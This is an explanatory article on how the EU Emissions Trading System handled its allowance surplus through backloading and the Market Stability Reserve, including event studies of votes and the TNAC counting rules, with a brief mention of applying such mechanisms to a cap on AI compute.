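# Backloading and the Market Stability Reserve: automatic supply adjustment in emissions trading, and whether it could work for a cap on AI compute

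## How a cap on emissions can stop limiting anything

In emissions trading, also known as cap and trade, a government limits total pollution by issuing a fixed number of permits to pollute, which firms can buy and sell. The European Union has run such a scheme for greenhouse gases, the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), since 2005. By 2013 firms and traders held far more permits than they needed, and permits had become cheap. The EU first postponed some of its permit auctions, a temporary measure called backloading. Since 2019 it has relied on a standing rule, the Market Stability Reserve, which takes permits out of the auctions when too many are unused. Both measures respond to a cap that every firm obeys but that has little or no effect on what firms emit.

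### Allowances, surrender and price

Each EU permit, called an allowance, covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. The cap is the total number of allowances that the EU issues for a period. The European Commission's annual report, *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), puts the cap for power, heat, industry and shipping at 1,386 million allowances for 2024, 1,298 million for 2025 and 1,185 million for 2026. Aviation has a separate, small cap. The system covers more than 12,000 plants, airlines and shipping companies, which produce about 40% of the EU's emissions.

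Governments auction up to 57% of the allowances under the cap. Most of the rest go free to manufacturers, because the EU fears that factories facing the full cost would move to countries with weaker climate policies. The number of free allowances depends on a benchmark, the average emissions per unit of product at the most efficient 10% of plants. If the benchmark is 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product, a factory that makes a million tonnes and qualifies for the full benchmark gets 700,000 free allowances. If it emits 800,000 tonnes of CO2, it needs another 100,000. Power plants usually have to buy their allowances, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, so they are the most important buyers in what follows.

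Every year each firm reports its emissions and surrenders one allowance per tonne. The penalty for falling short was €40 per tonne in the first trading phase (2005 to 2007) and €100 in the second (2008 to 2012), according to the European Commission. A firm with spare allowances can sell them or keep them for a later year, which economists call banking.

The price of an allowance depends on how each firm compares it with the cost of cutting emissions. If an allowance costs €65, a factory gains by avoiding a tonne of emissions for €40, but it buys an allowance if its cheapest remaining cut costs €90. The same applies to free allowances, because a firm that uses one gives up the money from selling it. The price settles where the emissions that firms still find worthwhile equal the allowances on offer. The average auction price was €83.60 in 2023, €64.74 in 2024 and, according to the European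 Commission, €75.39 in the first half of 2026.

Because allowances can be banked, today's price depends on the prices traders expect later. A trader who expects an allowance to sell for €70 next year and wants a 5% return will pay up to €66.67 for it now. If enough such traders are in the market, the expected price rises each year by roughly the return they want. A change in that return therefore changes today's price even if nobody changes their view of the future.

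### When a cap binds

A cap is binding when it makes permits scarce now, or is expected to later, so that users do less of the capped activity than they otherwise would. Nobody can directly observe what firms would have emitted without the cap, so a fall in emissions is weak evidence that the cap is binding. In *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012), the European Commission reported that emissions under the system had dropped by more than 10% since the start of 2008, and that the economic crisis was clearly the major cause. The allowance price is better evidence, because nobody pays for a permit if they are sure there will always be enough. Any price above zero gives firms a reason to make the cuts that cost less than that price. When the price is low, the cap binds only weakly, because only the cheapest cuts are worth making.

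This example shows three cases that are easy to confuse. A government issues 100 permits a year for three years. Firms can save unused permits for later years, but all permits become worthless after the third year. "Demand" means the tonnes firms would emit if the permit price were zero.

| Case | Demand in years 1, 2 and 3 | Total demand | Total permits | Cuts the cap forces | Price in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
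| Cap above demand | 90, 90, 90 | 270 | 300 | 0 | zero |
| Tight year, covered by banked permits | 90, 110, 90 | 290 | 300 | 0 | zero |
| Slack now, scarcity expected | 90, 110, 110 | 310 | 300 | 10 | above zero |

With demand at 90 every year, ten permits are left over each time and the cap changes nothing. The EU was in this position at the end of its first trading phase. It had set the caps from estimates because it had no reliable emissions data, and the allowances turned out to exceed emissions. Firms could not carry allowances into the second phase, and in 2007 the price fell to zero. A thesis on those years, *The European carbon market (2005-2007)*, finds statistically that the ban on carrying allowances over may help explain the low prices, alongside other causes. That fits the example, because scarcity in later years cannot raise the price of permits that expire before then.

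In the table's middle row, the cap does not cut emissions in year 2, even though firms want to emit 110 tonnes and only 100 new permits are issued. Firms cover the other ten tonnes with permits they banked in year 1. Without banking, they would have had to cut ten tonnes in year 2. This case matters most for judging whether a cap works, because an official who looked only at the year 2 figures would conclude that the cap was cutting emissions by ten tonnes.

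Now suppose demand stays at 110 in year 3 and firms expect this. Over the three years they want to emit 310 tonnes but have only 300 permits, so they must cut ten tonnes. A permit left over in year 1 is valuable because they can use it later, so they start making cheap cuts at once. They might emit 87 tonnes in the first year, 107 in the second and 106 in the third, which uses up all 300 permits. The cap binds in year 1 even though 13 permits go unused that year.

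The last case depends entirely on expectations. If traders doubt that demand will recover, or suspect that the government will hand out extra permits when it does, the price in year 1 falls and firms do not make the early cuts. If demand then reaches 110, they have to make the same ten tonnes of cuts later and in less time.

### The surplus at the start of 2013

In the second phase the EU allowed banking into the next one, so unused allowances kept some value and piled up. The recession that began in 2008 pushed emissions down, and firms also used about 1.1 billion international offset credits, which represent emission cuts made outside the EU and which firms could surrender in place of allowances. The Commission's 2012 report gives the yearly balance, here in millions and with small rounding differences:

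| Year | Allowances issued and credits used | Emissions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,076 | 2,100 | −24 |
| 2009 | 2,105 | 1,860 | +244 |
| 2010 | 2,204 | 1,919 | +285 |
| 2011 | 2,336 | 1,886 | +450 |
| Total | 8,720 | 7,765 | +955 |

After another year of the same, firms and traders carried 1,749,540,826 allowances into 2013, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). That is about eleven months of emissions at the 2011 rate. Some statements from the time give a larger number. Connie Hedegaard, then the EU's climate commissioner, spoke of "almost two billion" in a press release that Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2013) reproduced. Third-phase allowances that the EU had sold in advance probably explain part of the gap, because the official figure leaves them out.

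As the surplus grew, the price of an allowance fell from more than €25 in mid-2008 to below €10 in the second half of 2011. In 2013 it reached what Climate Home News' *EU carbon credit surplus doubles in 2012* described as record lows, under €5 for much of the year. *Last-minute power plant hedging will push up carbon prices* reported that the advisory firm Point Carbon had predicted €22 for 2011 and €25 for 2012, because it expected power companies to rush to buy allowances.

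The EU's cap in 2013 fits the third case in the example, because the price stayed above zero. The law reduced the cap by 1.74% a year with no end date, and banked allowances stayed valid, so allowances would eventually become scarce. But the Commission expected a surplus of around two billion allowances to last through most of the period to 2020. The prospect of a shortage made the cap binding, but only weakly, because the shortage was many years away.

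People disagreed about whether this was a problem. When the Commission consulted firms, governments and others on reform in 2012 and 2013, some respondents argued that the number of allowances still limited total emissions, and that a low price only showed how little more firms had to do to meet the target. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2014) accepted that the cap guaranteed the total, but argued that a low price would make later cuts more expensive. Power stations and factories last for decades, and companies that plan them while carbon is nearly free will build ones that emit too much. The respondents' argument is sound if holders of allowances look far ahead and require only a modest return for waiting, because a low price then reflects low expected costs of cutting emissions. There is reason to doubt that they did, because of who held the surplus.

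### Why power companies hold allowances on purpose

Power companies sell much of their electricity well before they generate it. Suppose a company agrees today to deliver a million megawatt-hours in two years at a fixed price, from a coal plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. It will need 900,000 allowances, which cost €9 million at €10 each. If the company waits and the price rises to €25, they cost €22.5 million, and the extra €13.5 million comes out of its profit because it can't raise the electricity price. So the company hedges: it buys the allowances when it sells the electricity and holds them until it needs them. A healthy carbon market therefore always contains a surplus of unused allowances. Without that surplus, power companies could not cover their forward sales, and the market would have no buffer for a cold winter or an industrial upswing.

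The right size for the stock is much less clear. At a Commission expert meeting in October 2013, a representative of the Italian utility ENEL proposed 762 to 956 million allowances, and one from the research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance proposed 1.2 to 1.3 billion. The Finnish utility Fortum suggested 40 to 50% of the following year's cap, which was then about 810 to 1,013 million. *The Role of Hedging in Carbon Markets* (Schopp and Neuhoff, 2013) modelled the behaviour of power companies and found that hedging could absorb a surplus of 1.1 to 1.6 billion. The estimates vary widely partly because no law requires the companies to disclose their hedging positions in full. The experts warned that if companies had to report their positions, they might answer strategically, and officials could hardly check what they said. All of these figures are below 1,750 million, but they imply that the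 unwanted part of the surplus was anywhere from 150 million to almost a billion allowances.

Who holds that unwanted part matters to the dispute about the low price. *Banking of Surplus Emissions Allowances* (Neuhoff, Schopp and colleagues, 2012) argues that power companies at first bought up the surplus for hedging. Once they had enough, others had to hold the rest as a speculative investment. A power company that hedges reduces its risk by holding an allowance, whereas a speculator takes on risk and wants a higher return for it. Suppose everyone expects a price of €30 in seven years. A buyer who accepts a return of 5% a year will pay about €21 today, and one who wants 15% will pay about €11. The price nearly halves although expected scarcity is the same. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of the price drop, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of a worsening economic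 outlook. If it is right, a large surplus weakens a cap even without any news about future demand.

In *Amending Decision (EU) 2015/1814 as regards ceasing the invalidation of allowances* (2026), the European Commission uses a working figure of 917 million excess allowances out of the original 1,750 million, and treats the other 833 million as an acceptable stock. The Market Stability Reserve now withdraws allowances when the stock exceeds 833 million, so that threshold reflects a policy choice as much as a measurement of what power companies need.

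The underlying problem, according to the 2014 assessment, was that the EU had fixed the supply of allowances years ahead, in better economic times, while demand moved with the economy, fuel prices and other policies. A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the computing work that developers use to train or run AI models. It can apply to a single training run, a cluster of chips, or a total that states or firms share out as permits. Whoever sets such a total also has to guess future demand. If the guess is too high, or developers can save unused permits for later, the cap may remain in force without restraining anyone.

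## Postponing auctions by decision: the stopgap of 2014 to 2016

Backloading, the EU's first response to the surplus, meant auctioning fewer allowances for three years and more later. The Commission proposed it in the summer of 2012. A version of the idea had already circulated in the European Parliament as a "set-aside", according to Carbon Brief's *Expert view* (2013). The proposal did not become law until February 2014, after a vote against it had set off the largest one-day fall in carbon futures up to that point.

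### Two laws and a schedule

The ETS Directive, the law behind the system, did not specify how the Commission should spread auctions over a trading period. To remove any doubt that it could delay them, the Commission first asked Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, to amend the directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1359/2013/EU* (2013) allowed the Commission to change the timetable "in exceptional circumstances", once only, and for at most 900 million allowances. The Commission first had to show that the change was unlikely to significantly harm industries that might move abroad to escape carbon costs. If it needed to delay more than 900 million, it would have to go back to Parliament.

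The schedule itself came in a second law, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 176/2014* (2014), which amended the auction rules:

| Year | Change in auctions (million allowances) | Total withheld at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −400 | 400 |
| 2015 | −300 | 700 |
| 2016 | −200 | 900 |
| 2017 and 2018 | none | 900 |
| 2019 | +300 | 600 |
| 2020 | +600 | 0 |

The size of the 2014 cut depended on how early it began. If the Commission could not spread the cut over more than nine months, it had to reduce it by 100 million allowances, plus another 100 million for each further quarter lost, and add the difference to the cuts for 2015 and 2016. The regulation took effect on 27 February, early enough for the full cut of 400 million.

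Postponing the auctions changed neither the cap nor the number of free allowances. The Commission justified the delay by citing the renewed economic slowdown and several temporary sources of extra supply, including international credits and the early sale of third-phase allowances. It had arranged some of those early sales itself in 2011, when, expecting the economy to keep recovering, it brought forward auctions from 2013 and 2014 so that power companies could hedge. A little over two years later, it postponed auctions because the recovery had not come.

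### The votes of April and July 2013

Parliament voted on the first of these laws on 16 April 2013. Germanwatch reports that it began with a one-sentence amendment rejecting the Commission's proposal, tabled by Eija-Riitta Korhola, a Finnish member of the centre-right group. The amendment passed by 334 votes to 315, with 63 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Greenhouse gas emission allowance trading* (2013). Ten members changing sides would have reversed the result, and Modern Power Systems reported that some members had admitted voting the wrong way.

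Some opponents wanted a deeper reform and feared that tampering with supply would damage confidence in the market, while others thought a higher carbon price would hurt European industry and raise household energy bills, according to a parliamentary statement quoted by Out-Law News (2013). The governments of Britain, France and Italy backed the plan, while Poland's environment minister welcomed its defeat, BBC News' *EU parliament rejects plan to boost carbon trading* reported, and 22 British Conservatives voted against their own government's position.

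After the defeat, Parliament declined in a second vote to close the matter, as Hedegaard, the climate commissioner, pointed out in a statement quoted by Parnell (2013). The proposal went back to the environment committee.

Traders reacted as if the vote were close to final. Futures, which are contracts to buy allowances at a later date, closed at €3.09 that day, down from €4.76 the day before, according to Deeney, Cummins and colleagues (2016), in *Influences from the European Parliament on EU Emissions Prices*. That is a fall of 35%. Press reports from the day give larger figures because they measure to the lowest point, which Hallerman (2013), in *EU Parliament Rejects Proposal to Prop Up Carbon Market*, put at €2.63. The Mercator Research Institute's *EU-ETS will need tweaking after climate treaty* (2016) gives "almost 43 percent", which matches the log return, the logarithm of the price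 ratio (ln(3.09/4.76) = −0.43). A log return is nearly the same as a percentage for small changes, but it overstates a fall this large.

On 3 July Parliament approved an amended version by 344 votes to 311, with 46 abstentions, according to its record of that day. The limits described above come from this version. The carbon price had dropped by around 10% before the vote and then recovered to above €4, according to RenewEconomy's *EU ETS fix wins approval, raises carbon price*. The next day the blogger lowcarbonkid (2013), in *Carbon price rises following European backloading vote*, recorded a price of €4.68, up €0.35, which is a rise of about 8%, not the 12% stated in the post. Parliament and the Council completed the law in December.

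The price fell €1.67 in a day after the no vote and rose by only a fraction of that after the yes vote. Expectations may account for much of the difference, because a vote moves the price only as far as it surprises people. Most observers expected the plan to pass in April. Suppose traders had put the chance at 70%. The price before the vote, €4.76, would then have been the average of €3.09 after a no and about €5.48 after a yes, weighted by those odds. A yes would have raised the price by only €0.72, although the news would have been just as important.

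### Why postponement alone should do little

In theory, neither vote should have mattered much. In a simple example, a government issues 100 permits in each of two periods. Firms can save permits from the first period for the second, but they cannot borrow from the second. In each period, they cut emissions by two tonnes for every €1 of the permit price. For simplicity, nobody demands a return for holding a permit, so the price is the same in both periods as long as firms are saving permits.

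Now the government moves 20 permits from the first period to the second. In the left half of the table, firms had planned to save 40 permits (if permits were free, they would emit 80 tonnes in the first period and 160 in the second). In the right half, they had planned to save 10 (they would emit 110 and 130 tonnes).

| | Bank of 40: before | Bank of 40: after | Bank of 10: before | Bank of 10: after |
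|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits issued in periods 1 and 2 | 100, 100 | 80, 120 | 100, 100 | 80, 120 |
| Emissions in periods 1 and 2 | 60, 140 | 60, 140 | 90, 110 | 80, 120 |
| Permits saved | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Price in periods 1 and 2 | €10, €10 | €10, €10 | €10, €10 | €15, €5 |

With a bank of 40, firms save 20 permits instead of 40, and the government in effect saves the other 20 for them. Emissions and prices don't change. With a bank of 10, firms want to emit 90 tonnes in the first period, but only 80 permits exist. They have to cut another ten tonnes, which raises the price to €15. In the second period they have ten more permits than they planned for, and the price drops to €5.

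More generally, if the government postpones x permits and firms had planned to save b, emissions do not change in either period as long as x is no larger than b. If x is larger, first-period emissions fall by x − b and second-period emissions rise by the same amount. Total emissions are 200 tonnes in every column.

The EU's situation resembled the left half of the table. The surplus exceeded 2.1 billion allowances in 2013, according to Commission figures cited in *Understanding Carbon Trade Dynamics* (2025), and the EU planned to withhold at most 900 million. Climate Central (2013) reported the view that prices would rise enough for industry to cut emissions only if the EU cancelled allowances rather than just delaying them.

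This result depends on assumptions that only partly held in the EU market. One is that buyers in 2014 took into account the auctions due in 2019 and 2020. Firms that plan only two years ahead see fewer allowances on sale and pay more for them, and the price then falls when the postponed allowances arrive.

Another is free banking, which EU law allowed. But the example also treats every saved permit as equally easy to give up, which is not true of the allowances that power companies hold as a hedge. Taking 900 million out of a stock of 2.1 billion leaves 1.2 billion, near the bottom of the 1.1 to 1.6 billion that Schopp and Neuhoff thought hedging could absorb. If the true need was in the upper part of that range, power companies would have had to compete for what was left. Even if they needed less, a smaller stock would leave less for speculators to hold. If the speculators who require a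 return of 15% a year sell first, the remaining holders accept a lower return and today's price rises towards the price expected later. Backloading could therefore have raised prices for a few years without changing anyone's expectations of later prices. The effect would fade as the allowances returned to the market.

The third assumption is that everyone believes the permits will return. In the example with the bank of 40, if the 20 postponed permits never come back, firms have 180 permits across both periods instead of 200, and the price is €15 throughout. If traders think there is an even chance of this, the first-period price is €12.50, so the postponement works like a partial cancellation.

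### What the event studies found

A policy's effect is hard to identify from the carbon price alone, because the price also responds to the economy, energy demand and expectations about both. Bauer (2026) gives this as the reason for using event studies, which look at short periods around policy news. Researchers estimate how the price would have moved on those days without the news and attribute any remaining movement to the announcement. Fuel prices and the business cycle rarely change much within a day or two, so a large unexplained move probably comes from the news.

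In *Politics matters*, Koch, Grosjean and colleagues (2016) applied the method to 29 announcements about the supply of allowances, which they collected by hand. Their statistical model allows the link between the carbon price and its usual drivers to change over time. They found a series of large price drops while the EU was deciding on backloading. They also found that the EU's policy packages for 2020 and 2030 had raised the price, but its roadmaps for 2050 had not. They think the long argument over backloading shook traders' confidence in political support for reform, and probably in the trading system as a whole.

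The Mercator Research Institute, where Koch worked, dates the events to between 2008 and 2014 and notes that an allowance cost €9 in November 2012 before sliding to less than €3. In its summary, Koch says that the market reacted almost always negatively, "even in the case of positive news". The institute states that the recession and renewable energy account for only 10% of the price decline and that politics caused most of the drops. The 10% figure does not establish that politics was the cause, because the decline that fuel prices and economic data leave unexplained could also reflect traders slowly realising how large the surplus was, or speculators demanding higher returns to hold it. The price drops on announcement days are better evidence, because their timing links them to political news.

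Deeney and colleagues also studied 29 events, in their case decisions by the European Parliament between October 2007 and February 2014. They found 37 decisions and dropped eight that fell too close to others. For each remaining decision, they added up the log returns on futures from five trading days before to five days after, and compared the sum with the normal variation over the preceding 20 days. They assumed an expected return of zero, but using the recent average instead led to the same conclusions.

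| Decisions included | Number | Average change up to the decision day | Average change up to five days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | −3.6% | −6.0% |
| All except 16 April 2013 | 28 | −1.9% | −4.4% |
| Proposed by committees, the Commission or the Council | 19 | −4.1% | −7.9% |
| Proposed by political groups | 10 | −2.8% | −2.4% |
| Little news coverage beforehand | 16 | −4.9% | −10.5% |
| Much news coverage beforehand | 13 | −2.0% | −0.6% |

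The decline over the whole window remains statistically significant without the April vote. The figures for proposals by political groups and for well-covered decisions are not significant. Deeney and colleagues conclude that unexpected decisions move the price, and they recommend that the EU announce its plans further ahead, as central banks do.

The averages are weak evidence on backloading, though. The average fall on the decision day was 2.3 percentage points, and the April vote alone accounts for 1.5 of those points (a log return of −43% divided by 29). Many of the other decisions had little to do with supply, such as resolutions on climate conferences in Copenhagen and Doha and a proposal to tax electricity generation. The list includes the April rejection and the final adoption in December 2013 but omits the July vote, which was the best chance to see how good news about backloading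 affected the price.

A broader study suggests that surprise matters more than whether a policy should raise or lower the price. *What policy adjustments in the EU ETS truly affected the carbon prices?* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2017) examined 50 regulatory events since 2005 and found significant effects for 24 of them. Events that should lower the price had larger effects than events that should raise it. Announcements that repeated earlier ones or left supply and demand unchanged had almost no effect.

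A later paper, Känzig's *The Unequal Economic Consequences of Carbon Pricing* (2023), used only the unexpected part of the price change around each event. It identified 126 events between 2005 and 2019 and dropped 12 that coincided with major economic news, such as oil price shocks. Isolating the surprise matters a great deal for backloading, because traders had had eleven weeks to guess the outcome by the time Parliament voted in July. Much of the price recovery happened before the vote, so a study of the voting day alone would miss most of it.

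### How a vote on timing can change expected supply

If all traders had believed that the 900 million allowances would return to the market and had looked far enough ahead, the price should not have fallen 35% on the news that the EU would not postpone auctioning them. Either many traders cared mainly about the next few years, or they learned something from the vote about later policy.

The second explanation is that rejecting a postponement can make traders think a real cut is less likely. Suppose that in the two-period example traders see an even chance that the government will one day cancel 20 permits, and the price today is €12.50. The legislature then votes down a proposal to delay some permits, which would have had no effect of its own. Traders conclude that politicians who will not even delay permits will never cancel any, and the price drops to €10.

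Analysts reacted to the April vote in this way. Modern Power Systems quoted Stig Schjølset of Point Carbon as calling backloading "politically dead", and he thought the EU was very unlikely to agree on any market intervention before 2020. Grosjean, who co-wrote *Politics matters*, similarly concludes in his thesis, *Reforming the European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, that the laborious reform process exposed how little agreement there was on what the system was for. If each step forward showed how narrow the majority was, that would also explain why apparently good news could lower the price.

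The July vote fits this account, because supporters presented it as a first step. Parnell reported that day that Britain, France, Italy and Germany were calling for structural reform, which the Commission was supposed to work out. After the vote the price was €4.68, almost back to its level before the April defeat. The Mercator Research Institute's remark that the July vote did little to repair the damage is true only if that price is compared with the €9 of the previous November.

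Short-sighted traders could also have produced this pattern, by selling in April because the next three years' auctions would be larger than they had hoped, and buying again when the delay looked likely after all. Prices for different delivery dates could help separate the two explanations. If traders cared only about timing, contracts for delivery in 2014 should have fallen in April while those for delivery after 2020 held steady or rose, since no postponed allowances would arrive to depress the later price. If traders had lost faith in reform, both should have fallen. Fan and colleagues found that some events affected near and distant prices differently, and Hamadi (2025) uses a range of futures contracts to study expectations about the direction of carbon policy. For the backloading votes, the signal explanation has more direct support, from the analysts' words and from the run of price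 drops in the study by Koch and colleagues. But the two effects probably worked together, and nobody has cleanly measured the share of each.

A signal can also push the price up. After the EU tightened its rules in 2018, the price rose steeply, and *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019) suggests traders may have come to expect policymakers to intervene again.

### The 900 million allowances that did not come back

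The postponed allowances were due to return to the auctions, 300 million in 2019 and 600 million in 2020. In October 2015 Parliament and the Council adopted the law that created the Market Stability Reserve, which sent the 900 million to the reserve instead. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) counts them among the allowances that helped to remove the historical surplus.

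The promise of return lasted less than twenty months, and the EU dropped it more than three years before the first allowances were due back. At first, the EU replaced the fixed return date with a rule that the reserve would release allowances only when the surplus was small. The cap had not formally changed, and a trader who expected all the allowances to return before anyone ran short had no reason to pay more. But traders who had doubted the promise now had more reason to, and in the example the price moves from €10 towards €15 as those doubts grow. The doubts proved correct when the EU later decided to cancel most of the allowances in the reserve.

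Industry had reason to feel misled. The Commission had defended backloading in 2014 partly because it left the total number of allowances unchanged, and had concluded that carbon costs would stay within the range of its earlier projections. That assurance applied to a delay in auctioning the allowances, not to their removal. After 2015, if the EU proposed another temporary postponement, a firm would have been sensible to treat some of the allowances as permanently withdrawn. That would make the postponement more effective but the promise to return the allowances less credible. The regulation with the original timetable, including the 600 million allowances for 2020, formally remained in effect until 20 December 2023, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2014/176*.

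## Measuring the surplus: the number of allowances in circulation

Backloading was based on a one-off political judgement that the market held too many allowances. The Market Stability Reserve instead uses a yearly figure, the total number of allowances in circulation (TNAC), which is the Commission's estimate of how many unused allowances firms and traders held on 31 December. If the TNAC exceeds 833 million, the EU auctions fewer allowances over a later twelve-month period and puts the withheld allowances in the reserve. If it is below 400 million, the EU auctions more. These adjustments happen without a vote, so the legal definition of the TNAC matters a great deal.

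### How the Commission counts

The Commission adds up the allowances issued since the start of 2008, except those placed in the reserve. It then subtracts verified emissions since that date and any allowances that holders have voluntarily cancelled. International credits count as supply, because a firm that used a credit could keep an allowance. The law in force in 2018 excluded the years 2005 to 2007, whose allowances had expired (European Union, 2018).

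For the end of 2025 the European Commission made this calculation:

| Item | Allowances or tonnes | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances banked from 2008–2012 | 1,749,540,826 | Commission report of 2015 |
| Free allowances, 2013–2025 | 9,229,697,547 | EU registry |
| Allowances auctioned, 2013–2025 | 8,779,406,500 | Reports from the exchanges EEX and ICE |
| Allowances used under the Effort Sharing Regulation, 2021–2025 | 36,984,541 | Cancellations by national governments |
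| Allowances sold for the NER300 programme, which funds low-carbon projects | 300,000,000 | Sales by the European Investment Bank |
| International credits, 2013–2020 | 497,248,017 | EU registry |
| Total supply | 20,592,877,431 | |
| Verified emissions, 2013–2025 | 19,568,644,185 | EU registry, and the Swiss one for some airlines |
| Voluntary cancellations | 739,044 | EU registry |
| Total demand | 19,569,383,229 | |
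| TNAC (supply minus demand) | 1,023,494,202 | |

The registry is an electronic ledger of who holds each allowance. It also contains the emissions reports, which firms must submit by 31 March after an independent verifier has checked them. The Commission took its data for 2025 on 1 April 2026 and left out any emissions that firms reported later. Because it recalculates the total for the whole period each year, it can include late reports in the next count.

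The Commission subtracts emissions rather than surrendered allowances because firms surrender allowances only after the year has ended. On 31 December they still hold the allowances they need for that year's emissions. Adding up the balances in the registry would therefore overstate the surplus by roughly a year's emissions.

Emissions and surrendered allowances can also differ by law. Shipping joined the system in 2024, and shipping companies had to surrender allowances for only 40% of that year's 89.9 million tonnes of emissions, according to Nissen, Cludius and colleagues (2025) in *Trends and projections in the EU-ETS in 2025*. They count shipping emissions in full and find that plants and ships together emitted 42.6 million tonnes more than the year's supply of allowances covered. Counting only the 40% would have put supply about 11 million above demand. EU law also counts shipping emissions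 in full, but it counts the allowances that the EU cancels to match the exempt part as issued.

The formula has changed once. The Commission used to include the reserve's allowances in supply and then subtract them. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2022* (2023) put supply at the end of 2022 at 20,319,627,205, demand at 16,183,609,680 and the reserve at 3,001,222,787, which left a TNAC of 1,134,794,738. On 1 January 2023, 2,515,135,787 of the allowances in the reserve became invalid. Under the old formula, they would still have counted as issued but no longer as part of the reserve, so the TNAC would have risen to about 3.65 billion, although nobody had received any extra allowances. The current formula avoids this by leaving out every allowance placed in the reserve.

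The TNAC is a small difference between two large totals, so a 1% error in the emissions total for 2025 would make the TNAC wrong by 196 million allowances, or 19%.

### The counts since 2017

The Commission released the first count late on a Friday in May 2017, as Carbon Pulse's *EU Commission publishes first ETS circulation figures for MSR workings* reported. There have been ten so far:

| Count for 31 December | TNAC | Change from previous year (millions) |
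|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,693,904,897 | |
| 2017 | about 1,654,600,000 | −39 |
| 2018 | 1,654,909,824 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1,385,496,166 | −269 |
| 2020 | 1,578,772,426 | +193 |
| 2021 | 1,449,214,182 | −130 |
| 2022 | 1,134,794,738 | −314 |
| 2023 | 1,111,736,535 | −23 |
| 2024 | 1,148,049,585 | +36 |
| 2025 | 1,023,494,202 | −125 |

The European Commission (2017) published the first of these figures, and most of the others come directly from its notices and reports. For 2017, the European Commission (2019) gives only a rounded 1.65 billion, but it adds that 264,731,936 allowances went into the reserve over eight months as a result of this count. At the 2% monthly rate then in force, that implies a count of about 1,654.6 million. The 2023 figure comes from *What is the TNAC?*, a page by Homaio, a company that sells carbon investments. It is consistent with the number of allowances the Commission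 withdrew based on that year's count.

Backloading had already lowered the first count. If the EU had auctioned the 900 million postponed allowances on time and emissions had been the same, the TNAC for 2016 would have been about 2.6 billion.

Some of the later changes had little to do with demand. Because of Brexit, the EU suspended Britain's auctions and free allocation at the start of 2019. Britain issued its free allowances for 2019 in February 2020 and resumed auctions in March. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2019* (2020) therefore left these allowances out and moved them to the next year's count. British emissions for 2019 still counted as demand, so the TNAC was too low for 2019, and the delayed allowances raised it again in 2020. The reserve took in 24% of the TNAC at the time, so for every 100 million allowances missing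 from the count, the EU withdrew 24 million fewer over the following period.

The pandemic also raised the count for 2020. According to Nissen and colleagues, emissions from plants outside Britain fell from 1,415 million tonnes in 2019 to 1,253 million in 2020. The TNAC rose by 193 million that year, but one cannot tell from the total alone how much of the rise came from lower emissions and how much from the late British allowances.

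The rise in 2024 came mainly from extra auctions to pay for REPowerEU, the EU's plan to stop using Russian fossil fuels, according to a Commerzbank analyst quoted in FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises 3% on RePowerEU supply* (2025). Many of these allowances had been due for auction in the second half of the decade. Selling them early raised the TNAC, even though total supply up to 2030 had not increased by that amount.

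### From the count to the auctions

The European Commission's *Forthcoming publication of the annual surplus indicator* (4 May 2026) announced that the count for 2025 would be published on 29 May. The EU acts on that count from 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2027, withholding allowances in equal monthly amounts. The first withdrawals therefore come eight months after the end of 2025, and the last come 20 months after it.

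The delay is longer when measured from the event that caused the surplus. Suppose a recession begins in January 2027 and emissions fall at once. The drop appears in the count for the end of 2027, which the Commission publishes around the end of May 2028. The EU starts to reduce auctions in September 2028, 20 months after the recession began, and finishes in August 2029.

Something similar happened after the pandemic. The European Commission's *ETS Market Stability Reserve to reduce auction volume* (2021) reported the higher count in May, and the EU withheld about 379 million allowances between September 2021 and August 2022. By then demand had partly recovered, because emissions from plants rose by 84 million tonnes in 2021. There was still a reason to withdraw some allowances, since those left over from 2020 still existed. But the withdrawal supported the price in 2020 only to the extent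 that traders expected it.

Each count is also taken before the withdrawals based on the previous one are complete. Based on the count for 2024, the EU had to put 275,531,900 allowances into the reserve. It withheld 91,843,970 of them from auctions by the end of 2025 and the other 183,687,930 between January and August 2026, too late to affect the count for 2025. The Commission therefore based the next round of withdrawals on a surplus that the current round was already reducing. If demand rises quickly, a rule with this delay can keep removing allowances after the surplus has disappeared.

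Traders can reduce the effect of the delay by acting early. Auction results are public and firms report their emissions by the end of March, so analysts can estimate the TNAC before the official release. Traders who expect large withdrawals can then buy allowances months before the auctions shrink.

Counting the surplus more quickly would require more frequent emissions data. In April 2025, the California Air Resources Board (2025) published a count of permits for the first quarter of that year, including the 272 million in the reserve and price ceiling accounts of the joint market with Québec. Officials can count permits this quickly because the account balances are already in a database. But to calculate the surplus, they also need to know how much firms have emitted, which firms in the EU report once a year.

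### What the total misses

Airlines receive their own allowances, but not enough to cover their emissions, so they buy general ones from the same market as power stations. In 2024 they were 45 million allowances short, according to Nissen and colleagues. Until that year the TNAC excluded aviation, so the Commission still counted a general allowance as available after an airline had used it.

The count includes aviation only from 1 January 2024, so it still omits airlines' net demand between 2012 and 2023 and is too high as a result. *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026) puts that demand at 173 million allowances. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed subtracting it. The change would apply from 2028, starting with the count for 2027, according to *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), an article by ICAP, a network of governments that run or plan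 carbon markets. The proposal is not yet law, and the Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mentions a target of early 2027 for an agreement.

If the correction had applied to the count for 2025, the TNAC would have been about 850 million instead of 1,023 million. At either level, the EU withdraws whatever exceeds 833 million, so it would have withdrawn about 17.5 million allowances instead of 190 million.

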